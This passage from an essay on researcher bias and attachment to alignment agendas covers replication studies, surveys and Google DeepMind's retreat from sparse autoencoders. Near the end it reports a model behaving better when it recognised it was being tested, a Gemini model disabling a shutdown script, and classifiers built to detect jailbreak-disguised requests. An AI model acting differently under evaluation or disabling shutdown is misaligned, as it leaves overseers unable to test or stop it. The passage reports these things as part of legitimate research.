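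Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the alleged coding error does not exist and that their conclusions need no correction. They tested 883 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect in 88%, although they used a lenient threshold. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, from the newsletter Stats and Society, sides with Auspurg and Brüderl and quotes them as finding no significant effect in 81 of 84 versions. The results can differ this much because each pair decided which versions were reasonable, just as the original teams did.

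In a preprint of their reply, Breznau and Borjas add that Auspurg and Brüderl have checked more than ten studies and called every one of them fragile, which might be a sign of bias. The two critics might also be choosing to check studies that already look doubtful. We can't tell from their track record whether the four teams should count, so someone without a stake would have to go through the code. Until then, the study is weak evidence that opinions influence results, but it doesn't show how much. Borjas and Breznau themselves say that the effect could be anywhere from small to large.

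Even if the link is real, it might come from what the teams already believed rather than from what they wanted. To investigate this, researchers would need a record of which analyses each team tried and dropped, and in what order, but the 2022 experiment did not keep one. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) studied AI systems that analyse data on their own, giving them identical numbers with different labels and logging each command they ran. In a medical task, some ran more analyses or chose other methods when the label changed from alcohol to a vaccine. AI systems aren't a model of human scientists, but an alignment group could keep the same kind of log of its own analyses.

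### Allegiance in psychotherapy trials

Psychotherapy researchers have argued for decades about researcher allegiance, a researcher's preference for one kind of therapy. Trials by a therapy's supporters tend to favour it. In 2013 Thomas Munder and colleagues combined 30 earlier meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, about as strong as the political bias Ditto and colleagues measured in laboratory experiments.

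Supporters of a therapy can produce this pattern without misreporting anything. They might compare their therapy with a weakened version of a rival, or train their own therapists longer. Marta's group could do the same by tuning its sparse autoencoders for months and spending an afternoon on the simple classifier used for comparison. Her visiting colleague may have done the reverse, in which case Marta's complaint about the old software version would be fair.

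The correlation can also arise without any bias. Yan Leykin and Robert DeRubeis argued in 2009 that researchers may prefer a therapy because it did well in earlier trials, in which case the evidence caused the allegiance. Supporters may also get better results because they deliver their therapy more skilfully. Since nobody can assign researchers to believe in a therapy, the trials can't fully separate these explanations.

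Munder and colleagues also found that the correlation was larger in reviews whose authors already believed in allegiance bias. Researchers who study bias can therefore be biased in the same way. A funder who asks an expert on bias to judge Marta's agenda should also ask what that expert expected to find.

### Changing one's mind after a failed replication

The strongest evidence that scientists give up beliefs when they should comes from psychology, where large groups of laboratories have repeated well-known experiments with thousands of participants. The doctoral dissertation *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) followed 1,096 psychologists through several of these projects. Each read summaries of up to three published findings, estimated the probability that each effect was more than trivially small, and rated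 how much they wanted later research to support each finding. Between 12 and 18 months later, they read the results of the new studies and estimated the probabilities again.

McDiarmid used each person's first answers to calculate where Bayes' rule would put them if they trusted the new study.

| What the new results implied | First estimate | Estimate after the results | Estimate by Bayes' rule |
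|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is less likely to be true | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| The finding is more likely to be true | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists updated their beliefs by about 60% as much as Bayes' rule required when the evidence went against the finding, and by about 40% as much when it supported the finding. If they had been protecting established findings, they would have been slower to give them up than to endorse them. This looks more like conservatism than motivated reasoning.

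McDiarmid also tested whether psychologists' wishes affected their estimates. Those who wanted a finding to survive lowered their estimates more than others did, but only because they had started higher. Among people with the same first estimate, each extra point on the five-point scale of preference went with a final estimate about 2 percentage points higher. Someone who strongly wanted the finding to survive would therefore end up 4 or 5 points above someone who didn't care. The psychologists as a group ended up 23 points above the Bayesian figure, so something other than preference must explain most of the gap.

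Other signs of motivated reasoning were also weak or absent. Before seeing the results, half the psychologists learned how the replications would work and predicted how much various outcomes would change their minds. They later changed their minds slightly more than they had predicted. Firm believers in a finding did not become clearly more critical of a replication's methods after it contradicted them. People who rated themselves as experts on confirmation bias did no better than anyone else, but people who scored higher on intellectual humility did slightly better.

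The Bayesian figure may be too demanding because it assumes that the new study tests exactly the same effect as the old one. A psychologist who suspects that the effect depends on the setting has good reason to update less. But even those who gave the replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity were still at 17%, compared with 4% under Bayes' rule.

The study also has limits that matter more for Marta. Of the 1,820 psychologists who began, 40% dropped out or were excluded, and those who returned may have been more open-minded. Many probably guessed that the study was about changing one's mind and knew which answer would look good. Most importantly, the findings almost always belonged to someone else. A psychologist who would like a famous result to be true doesn't lose a job, students or software if it is false. McDiarmid's result is good evidence that a mild preference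 does little to stop people from updating on large, clear results, but much weaker evidence about someone whose career depends on the answer.

Researchers who collect the evidence themselves may even overreact to it. In *How do scientists update their beliefs?*, Protzko and Simons (2019) asked scientists in replication projects for their estimates before they collected data, after they saw their own laboratory's results, and after they saw everyone's. The 214 scientists in the later analysis changed their minds more than the evidence warranted. When a result was not statistically significant, their belief in the hypothesis fell sharply, largely regardless of the size of the measured effect.

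This contradicts McDiarmid's finding that psychologists update their beliefs too little. The two studies used different participants and calculated the ideal response differently, and either difference may explain the conflict. People who run an experiment may also treat "significant" and "not significant" as a verdict, while people who read a summary weigh the result against what they already thought. But neither group clung to its beliefs. If Marta ran the comparison with the simple classifier herself, she might overreact to a loss, and a funder who sees her become discouraged after one bad result shouldn't assume that she is being objective.

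Scientists seem far less willing to correct themselves in public. Rohrer and colleagues note that researchers seldom point out errors in their own studies or question their past conclusions, and that most corrections come from reviewers, critics and people who repeat the work. Their project collected statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own findings, and an accompanying survey suggested that such doubts are common but rarely made public. Marta may have lost some confidence in a paper that her publication list still presents without a warning. If so, people who judge her agenda by its published claims would think her more stubborn than she is.

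### The price of changing field

A scientist loses nothing by changing her mind about a replication, but she may lose a great deal by giving up her line of work. In a 2025 article in Nature, Ryan Hill and colleagues studied how new research fares when scientists move away from their earlier work. They measured the size of each move, or "pivot", by how little the journals cited in a paper overlap with those cited in its author's earlier papers.

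Hill and colleagues found that, across millions of papers, those further from their authors' earlier work had less impact. About 7% of the papers closest to that earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field, compared with about 2% of those furthest from it. The same pattern appeared in patents and in nearly every field, and the penalty for moving away from earlier work has grown over the past five decades.

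Hill and colleagues found that scientists who moved further from their earlier work wrote less influential papers, even when outside events had pushed or pulled them into new areas. These events included the retraction of work they had relied on and the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers studied such events because scientists may otherwise move when their work is going badly, in which case their papers would have been less influential anyway.

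Citations are an imperfect measure of what Marta cares about. A newcomer lacks an audience in her new field, so her paper may attract fewer citations than an equally good one by someone well known there. But papers from large pivots were also less likely to be published, which suggests that some of the work was weaker.

The earlier calculation assumed that Marta would produce nothing for half a year and then work at full strength. Hill's results suggest a longer period of reduced output. Suppose Marta's work in the new agenda is worth 6 units a year for the first two years and 12 after that, while staying is worth 8 a year. She is 4 units behind after two years and needs one more year to catch up, so switching is better only if she has more than three years left, rather than 1.5. The two years are a guess, because Hill and colleagues measured how far the papers fell short but not how long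 a scientist takes to recover.

So some of what looks like stubbornness is probably a sensible response to the penalty for moving, but that penalty depends on how far a researcher moves. Moving from sparse autoencoders to another alignment agenda with the same models and conferences would be a small pivot by this measure. Marta's move from physics to interpretability was much bigger, and she got through it. Before citing the pivot penalty as a reason to stay, she should consider how far she would be moving.

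### Who keeps a failing project alive

Scientists also affect which ideas other people are willing to pursue. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this by comparing the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose leading scientist had lived.

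After the death, the scientist's former collaborators published far less in the field. People who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more, and their papers were more likely than usual to be highly cited. Many of these people were new to the field and drew on different earlier work. The timing of a death has little to do with the state of the research, so the loss of the scientist probably caused the change.

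Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a field's leader while the leader is alive. This could happen even if the leader is unbiased, because newcomers may expect hostile reviews or think there is little left to do in a field with such a strong figure. We also don't know whether the leaders overrated their own approaches. Strong leadership may therefore have a drawback that never appears in the leader's own estimates, since nobody sees the papers that outsiders decided not to write. If Marta's group leader is the most famous person in interpretability, a lack of published criticism is weak evidence that the agenda is sound.

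Drug companies give more direct evidence of people continuing failing projects, because drugs go through trials in a fixed order and regulators decide whether they work. Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002, comparing established companies with young ones that had not yet brought a drug to market.

The young companies were more likely to move a drug from the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, to the second, which looks for signs that the drug works. But their results in the second phase were less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to the third phase or won approval. The difference was larger among young companies with plenty of cash.

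Small companies dropped fewer of their drugs after the first phase than larger companies did, but they should have dropped more if their drugs had just been worse from the start. Guedj and Scharfstein argue that the managers of a company with one viable drug don't want to abandon it, because the company has little reason to exist without it. Managers of larger companies can drop a drug and move its staff to another, although AstraZeneca's later reform of its project decisions suggests that large companies find this difficult too.

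The managers may have fooled themselves, or they may have known that the odds were poor and carried on with their shareholders' money. The trial records fit both explanations, and they also fit a company that would rather take a small chance of success than close. In each case, having only one project makes continuing attractive.

Marta is more like the young company than the large one, because she has one agenda and two students who depend on it. A laboratory with several agendas could tell her that interpretability had failed and offer her another project, which would remove one of her reasons for defending it. The finding about cash suggests that a larger grant would make her slower to abandon her agenda unless the funder attached conditions.

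### How large the bias looks and where the studies disagree

The NeurIPS authors made the largest error. Their median answer of 70% implies odds more than six times those implied by the real acceptance rate, while Herd's model of combined biases produced a factor of 2.31. But the NeurIPS figure reflects everything that could make an author optimistic, including neglect of the acceptance rate. McDiarmid came closer to isolating the effect of wanting something to be true, and found that a strong preference raised the odds by only about a fifth.

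These results can both be right. The NeurIPS authors were predicting the success of their own work before the decisions, while McDiarmid's psychologists were revising an opinion about someone else's work after reading a large study. We would expect both results if attachment mainly inflates a researcher's starting estimate and does much less to keep them from accepting clear evidence. We would also expect them if people overrate their own work more than work they merely like. Researchers could test both ideas by asking the same authors to rate their own papers and a colleague's, before and after the decisions.

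If attachment mainly inflates the starting estimate, the inflation should last longest in Marta's estimate of risk reduction. But the NeurIPS figures don't justify dividing that estimate by six or any other number. Authors' predictions there can be compared with the conference's acceptance rate, but no one knows what share of alignment agendas succeed.

The studies of beliefs also show more willingness to change course than the studies of behaviour do. Psychologists moved their estimates from 63% to 28% after a few minutes of reading, while young drug companies kept poor drugs in trials and scientists who doubt their own findings seldom announce it. Scientists risk little by changing their minds in a confidential survey, but acting on that change can damage their careers. A researcher who stays with an agenda may therefore have less faith in it than her behaviour suggests. A funder who wants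 her real view should ask for it separately from her plans, preferably when no grant depends on the answer.

These records provide the least evidence about sunk costs. Senior NeurIPS authors were somewhat better calibrated than newcomers, so there is no sign that a long career makes people more optimistic, but someone with a long career may not have spent many years on one idea. Rastogi and colleagues could have asked each author how many months they had spent on the paper and checked whether those who had spent longest were the most overconfident.

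## What alignment researchers say about their own and other agendas

Alignment researchers have rated one another's agendas in several surveys, and a few people have written about the motives behind their own beliefs. The surveys have mostly measured which agendas the whole group prefers. Surveyors could estimate researchers' bias toward their own agendas by comparing how researchers rate the agenda they work on with how everyone else rates it.

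### Which agendas respondents prefer

In 2024 AE Studio, a company that also does alignment research, posted a questionnaire on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers write. About 125 alignment researchers answered. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that they were most enthusiastic about interpretability and about evaluations, which test what models can and will do. Next came practical methods for changing the behaviour of current models, then plans to have AI systems solve alignment, and finally theoretical work.

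An agenda could top a ranking by average rating simply because many respondents work on it. Suppose 40 of 100 respondents work on interpretability and 10 on theory, and everyone rates their own agenda 5 out of 5 and every other agenda 3. Interpretability then averages 3.8 and theory 3.2, even though respondents who work on neither rate the two equally.

Berg and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how the community would rate each direction, and were impressed by how accurate the predictions were. But if each respondent assumed that everyone else shared their opinions, the predictions would match the ratings exactly, however biased the ratings were. Respondents didn't always assume this, since most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did.

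The sample may also be unusual. Most respondents were under 30, and about 40% had been in the field for at least two years. One reader who gave up on the questionnaire halfway suspected that it had attracted junior people with time to spare. The surveyors answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a sister survey of about 250 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The respondents, whom AE Studio recruited in the same way, rated global health and animal welfare among the most promising causes. In the comments, someone with data from a larger survey of the movement reported that people working in it put AI risk and biosecurity first. If recruiting through forum posts can change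 how causes rank, it could also change how agendas rank.

AE Studio also had a stake in the results. It wants to pursue neglected approaches, which Berg and colleagues say would probably fall into the unpopular theory group. Respondents generally doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment, which Berg and colleagues took as support for neglected approaches. They did not count the low ratings for theory against those approaches, and suggested instead that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and brings more prestige. They may be right, and they were open about their interest, but they questioned respondents' motives only for the result that was unwelcome to AE Studio.

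### Asking specialists about their own areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, starting with first authors whose papers they considered good examples of each area, and 53 took part. Respondents picked the fields that matched their expertise. For each area, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They also said whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

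O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. Research on forecasting new capabilities came first with 21.25, and work on testing and applying interpretability methods scored 17.5. However, only three people rated the importance of the forecasting research, and all of them gave it a 5. If one had given it a 2, its score would have been 17, tied for fourteenth place.

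Because respondents rated areas they knew, most of the ratings probably came from people with some attachment to the area. O'Brien and colleagues hoped this would make any bias more uniform. If every specialist inflated their ratings equally, the ranking of the areas would stay the same but all the scores would be too high, which would mislead a funder deciding whether to spend money on any of these areas. Specialists may also inflate their ratings unequally, since vaguely defined areas leave more room for it. O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because they collected the answers anonymously.

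They were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. But respondents rated about five areas on average. If each area had a 50% chance of being rated that highly, we would expect about 51 of the 53 respondents to give at least one area such a rating. The result therefore doesn't imply much optimism about any particular area.

Some respondents showed restraint. Eight people rated the importance of eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to reveal what it knows) at 4.25 on average, but they gave only 3.25 to the idea that $10 million would bring significant progress. Specialists who only wanted to attract money would have had good reason to rate that higher. Theoretical topics in machine learning were rated near the bottom, although by people who were presumably familiar with them. Those people may never have thought of their research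 as a way to prevent disasters, so they would have had little reason to avoid rating it low.

### Where the next dollar should go

In February 2026, the organisers of a small conference on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future) polled the people due to attend. *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026) reports answers from the 59 who agreed to share them. Respondents could choose up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14. The top choices included advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between China and the United States.

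Some of these respondents may think technical research is the most valuable work in the field but have chosen policy because technical research already gets more money. Marta could give that answer while greatly overrating her own agenda. A critic of the survey also said that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had recommended memos that promoted one of the options. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before reading the memos.

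*What is the alignment community thinking*, a survey from the same year, comes closest to comparing insiders with outsiders. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on making AI systems compassionate towards all beings that can suffer, asked 14 panellists, and then readers of a public forum, whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) was more important than extra work on existential risks. CaML describes most of the panellists as focused on s-risks. On a scale from −5 to +5, the panel averaged +1.2 and the public respondents −1.2.

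The gap is 2.4 points, about a quarter of the scale. This figure is rough because the panel was small and its members disagreed so much that its average alone could be off by nearly two points either way. A reader counted only about seven of the 14 panellists as working mainly on animals, digital minds or suffering, so many of the "insiders" may not have been insiders. The panellists thought their topic deserved more attention, but both groups disagreed with the claim that s-risk research was on track.

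One reader of CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on how he defined the terms. Respondents could choose whichever definition suited them, as in Dunning's experiments.

### Why an insider's higher rating is hard to interpret

None of these surveys reported separately how people rated their own agenda and how others rated it, and nobody has measured how large the bias is in this field. Berg and colleagues released their raw data, so somebody could make this comparison if respondents described their work in enough detail, though the gap between the two ratings would not measure bias alone.

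Researchers join agendas they already believe in, so selection affects their judgments before sunk costs can. AI researchers in general are a useful comparison because most did not choose to work on alignment. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 54% of respondents considered alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in AI, but that they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Alignment researchers presumably do, and many thought so before they started working on it.

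Insiders also know more. Marta has seen results that outsiders haven't, and some of them may be good reasons for confidence. She has also seen unpublished failures, which could lower her rating.

Only what remains would be bias, and some of that may be the outsiders', since Marta's critics have motives too. A two-point gap could mean she is two points too high, they are two points too low, or both are off by one.

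### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by recording people's ratings before they join an agenda and then assigning some of them at random. Training programmes that match newcomers with alignment mentors would suit this, because many newcomers would be happy with either of two projects and organisers could assign them by lottery with little harm to anyone.

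Before the matching, every newcomer would estimate the probability of the same concrete claims about each agenda, for example that within five years an auditor will use an interpretability tool to catch a deception that simpler tests missed. The organisers would then assign the people in the lottery to one of three groups. The first would work on interpretability. The second would work on something else but follow the interpretability group closely by attending its meetings, seeing its unpublished failures and rerunning some of its experiments. The third would work on something else and have no special contact with interpretability. A year later, everyone would answer the same questions again.

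The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented).

| Group | Estimate before | Estimate a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose interpretability | 35% | 43% |
| Lottery: works on interpretability | 25% | 33% |
| Lottery: follows interpretability | 25% | 22% |
| Lottery: no special contact | 25% | 25% |
| Chose another agenda | 15% | 15% |

An ordinary survey taken after a year would find a 28-point gap between people who chose interpretability and people who chose something else. Selection accounts for 20 of those points, which were there before anyone started work. In the lottery, where the groups started out equal, working on the agenda added 8 points. People who followed the research without joining became 3 points less hopeful, which is the effect of knowing more. People who worked on the agenda ended up 11 points above people who knew nearly as much, and this is the best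 estimate of the bias. It is less than half of the survey gap, but larger than the 8 points that working on the agenda seemed to add.

The second group would always know slightly less than the first, and its members would have their own projects to be loyal to, so the 11 points might include some real knowledge and some rivalry. The organisers could reduce the problem of unequal knowledge by also asking questions that resolve within months. Greater knowledge should make the first group's forecasts more accurate, whereas attachment would mostly make them higher. Running the lottery across several agendas would also help, because extra knowledge should raise the ratings of some agendas and lower others, while attachment should raise them all.

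The organisers would also have to count everyone in the group the lottery assigned them to. If the figures omitted newcomers who became disillusioned and left, the first group would look more hopeful than it was.

If estimates typically vary by 20 points from person to person, the organisers would need about 50 people in each lottery group to have a good chance of detecting an 11-point difference. To detect 5 points, roughly the effect of a strong preference among McDiarmid's psychologists, they would need about 250 per group. Berg and colleagues reached only about 125 alignment researchers, so several programmes would have to cooperate or run the lottery for several years. People willing to accept either project are also probably less attached to it than Marta is to hers after four years. The organisers would have to keep collecting estimates for years to find out whether the bias grows.

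### What people say about their own motives

Without such an experiment, we mostly have to rely on what people say about themselves. One writer trained in mathematics and computer science considered a career in AI safety, but later concluded that their belief in AI risk came mostly from biased thinking. Their skills already brought them good pay, enjoyment and respect, so all they still wanted was "cosmic significance", which a chance to save the world offered. They also blamed language, since a "self-driving" car sounds like an agent with intentions, while a "pre-driven" car sounds like a machine following rules. Finally, they blamed the habit of expressing the number of possible future lives in enormous powers of ten but probabilities in ordinary percentages, which makes tiny probabilities feel absurd.

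This is a candid account of a motive, but it is little evidence about how likely AI risk is. The writer also suggested that the probability of AI safety work being effective might be below 10⁻⁵⁰, while admitting that the argument was a rough draft. Finding a motive for having believed something too strongly doesn't justify such an extreme estimate in the other direction. Someone who has just decided against a career also has a motive to find it pointless.

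In 2018, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch drafted an overview of biases that could distort judgments about AI risk. A prospective co-author asked him to remove it from their paper, fearing that AI researchers would not know the psychology, and he published it years later. The overview includes escalation of commitment, to which he thought software teams were especially prone, and the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. He worried that developers would trust a dangerous system because they had spent so long with it. Marta sees sparse autoencoders every day, so she could come to trust them for the same reason. But Critch was describing other people's biases, which experiments on the bias blind spot found are usually easier to see than one's own.

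The most detailed account of self-deception comes from outside the field. Linch Zhang, himself an effective altruist, quoted it in a critique of motivated reasoning among effective altruists. In the 1990s, a consultant estimated the cost-effectiveness of a new medical device for a company that paid him well but never pressured him. When he reread his article about ten years later, he saw that he had "shaded things in favor of the device" at almost every decision. He had felt objective at the time, and the peer reviewers noticed nothing because each choice was small and reasonable.

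Ten such choices, each improving the result by 5%, would have made the device look 63% better than it should have. A researcher could make a theory of change look better than it is in the same way, one step at a time, much as small biases multiply in Herd's model.

Zhang argued that if such shading is common, careful reanalysis should usually lower an organisation's estimate of its own impact. He gave several examples from the movement where it had, and noted that organisations rarely conclude from internal analyses that their work isn't worth the money. He admitted that his examples were limited. Critics also tend to pick estimates that look too high, so their corrections would mostly lower them even if errors were random. One reader who assesses AI projects for funding reported the opposite experience, and had usually concluded that a project was nearly as likely to do harm as good.

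A year later Zhang publicly reviewed his own critique and judged it largely a waste of time, because he knew of no decision it had improved. Some readers disagreed, saying it had probably influenced people who never told him.

### What introspection can establish

Someone who admits to a motive is probably right that they have it. The mathematician could recognise the wish for significance, and Marta can recognise that she would hate to disappoint her students. It is much harder for them to notice whether the motive changed a belief, and by how much, because people don't notice when they search selectively for reasons, as Kunda argued.

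Finding no bias in your own reasoning is weak evidence that you have none. In a comment on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one person asked himself whether he was interpreting the results to defend an earlier prediction, or because he wanted a more hopeful future. He decided this was possible but unlikely. He was right to ask, but he would probably have reached the same answer if he had been biased.

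People can also have motives for admitting bias. One commenter on Zhang's critique noticed an urge to vote for anything critical of effective altruism, and attributed it partly to belonging to a group that prides itself on self-criticism. The commenter doubted the critique would have been as popular coming from an outsider. In such a group, Marta could gain standing by admitting she might be biased, as long as she kept working on the same agenda.

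The consultant had better evidence than introspection because he could reread his article and check each choice after his interest in the device had ended. Marta could do the same with an old grant proposal by marking each assumption and asking what she would have written if she had been proposing a rival agenda. Other people can also check testimony that refers to specific results, such as Neel Nanda's explanation of why his interpretability team at Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

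## Alignment agendas that were dropped, narrowed or defended

Nanda's team is the best-documented case of alignment researchers moving away from their own agenda, because they published their goals, test results and reasons along the way. They work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. The field's most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a whole network, so that people could in principle understand everything it computes. In March 2025 the team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and by December it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its goal.

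### What the team hoped for and what it tested

Interest in sparse autoencoders grew quickly from October 2023, when researchers at Anthropic used one to split a small language model's activity into thousands of readable features. The Google DeepMind team said in its first progress update, in 2024, that its two main goals were to scale the technique to larger models and do more basic science on it. In a later exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, Nanda said the early hopes were that the technique would find things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, represent each one crisply and, ideally, account for all of the model's activity.

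At first the team measured progress mainly by reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activity using a few features at a time, then rebuilds the activity from that description, and the reconstruction error is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Researchers could lower the error without using more features, but they couldn't say what a given reduction would let anyone do.

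The team then tried to detect harmful requests to a chat model, a practical task that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described in March 2025. Some of the requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to trick a model into complying. The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. They chose the task partly because they expected sparse autoencoders to do well. A classifier that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data, and so should cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

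A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data, and one using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse than one trained on the original, so the autoencoder was probably discarding information the task needed.

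Smith and colleagues were disappointed and suspected that they had trained the autoencoders on the wrong kind of text. They retrained them on conversations, which closed only about half the gap. They might not have looked for this fault if their features had won, just as Marta would not have looked for faults in a comparison that favoured hers. But they reported that the repair had failed. They also noted that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders in one way. The features had helped them find and remove accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which might otherwise have misled the linear probe.

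Two junior researchers whom Nanda was mentoring ran a broader test with the same outcome. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) picked the best ordinary method for each of 113 classification datasets, then checked whether they could do better by also choosing from classifiers built on sparse autoencoders. The extra classifiers gave no consistent advantage, even when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

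Kantamneni and Engels, in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, admitted that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and had repeatedly been misled by promising early results. In one test, classifiers built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last word of a text, and on 19.6% when they combined information from every word. The ordinary methods were still using only the last word, however. Kantamneni and Engels had a clear motive to stop at 19.6%, but they let the ordinary methods use the whole text too, and the autoencoders' share fell to 8.7%.

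### The decision of March 2025

Smith and colleagues announced that they were deprioritising basic research on sparse autoencoders. They no longer expected the technique to transform interpretability, and they suspected that the field had invested too much in it. They still thought it useful for exploring a model when researchers don't know what they are looking for, so they narrowed the agenda rather than dropping it.

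Smith and colleagues said that the harmful-request test would not have been enough by itself. Other groups had found that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at making a model forget information and at steering its behaviour. The few clear successes mostly involved easy or contrived tasks, and Smith and colleagues argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if sparse autoencoders were a real breakthrough.

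This reasoning is sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a breakthrough technique would beat simple methods on any given task 50% of the time, and a mediocre one 20% of the time. Someone who starts out 60% confident that a technique is a breakthrough should drop to 48% after one loss and 19% after four. The 19% figure assumes that the losses are independent, but several of the tests used the same publicly released autoencoders, and Nanda co-authored one of the outside papers. If one flaw in those autoencoders caused all four losses, they would count as little more than one, and the right figure would be closer to 48%.

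Marks objected that the harmful-request test gave little evidence about sparse autoencoders. Even a perfect autoencoder might lose to a linear probe, because someone who knows which concept to detect and has labelled examples can train a classifier for exactly that concept. He thought losses to simple methods should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general. Nanda replied that several failures together had changed his mind, although he felt most strongly about the harmful-request test. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

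In March the team reached the comfortable conclusion that a tool was to blame and kept its faith in the wider field, but it soon went further. In July 2025 Nanda told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability was probably dead. He had once hoped for a small chance of an enormous benefit, but now expected a high chance of a moderately large one.

### The team's diagnosis of itself

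The team explained its larger change of direction at the start of December in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would now choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of highly capable AI and judge its work by results on measurable tasks.

The team blamed much of its slow progress in 2024 on using reconstruction error to measure success. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the same week, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. Reconstruction error was a mediocre measure, but it gave the team a number they could try to improve. This looks like the mistake Kahneman and Klein described, in which people answer an easier question in place of a hard one. People can make this mistake without any motive, although a researcher who enjoys building autoencoders has less reason to notice it.

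Nanda's team also admitted a bias toward exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and had two good examples. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model could tell it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activity on prompts about tests with its activity on prompts about real users, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction, although Nanda's team would have predicted in 2024 that they would. In the second example, Google's Gemini had disabled a script that would have shut it down, and Nanda thought this might be a real sign of danger. His colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once they clarified the instructions,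 it always complied.

The third fault the team described was that many researchers stay too long with unproductive lines of work. It also wrote that curiosity-driven science is probably over-represented because researchers find it appealing. It gave no counts for either claim. As remedies, it proposed time limits and proxy tasks.

This account may be partly biased, because the team was recruiting others to its new approach, and people who have just left an agenda have reasons to describe it as a mistake. The team considered whether it was only trying to look useful to Google, and concluded that it had plenty of freedom and sincerely thought the new approach was best. That is probably true, but the team would have reached the same conclusion by introspection even if it were false. The claim about reconstruction error is the best supported, because the 2024 goals and the later tests are on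 record. The claim about fancy methods rests on a few striking examples, and the claim about persistence rests on the team's impression of its colleagues.

### Whether the change came late

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, commented that most people pivot quietly and thanked Nanda for writing about it. He also said the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in machine learning safety. He blamed the approach's long dominance partly on a culture of genius worship around Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and pioneer of the field.

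The criticism was available. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which was circulating by May 2024, described a talk whose speaker struggled to answer when asked what the point of interpretability was. Nanda's team thanked Rohin Shah, a senior colleague at Google DeepMind, for being right about many of its new points well before the team was. A reader of the March announcement recalled that his group had found in 2023 that simple methods worked well for classifying and steering, and regretted that it hadn't publicised the result more. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda and his colleague Arthur Conmy co-wrote with many others, listed problems with sparse autoencoders.

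In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) made the most useful argument that the disappointment with sparse autoencoders was foreseeable. They reviewed earlier methods that raised hopes and then disappointed. One was saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of an image that drove a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers. In a 2023 project, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a large model that handled one task, but their explanation weakened when the format of the task changed slightly. Someone who knew this record should have expected less from sparse autoencoders.

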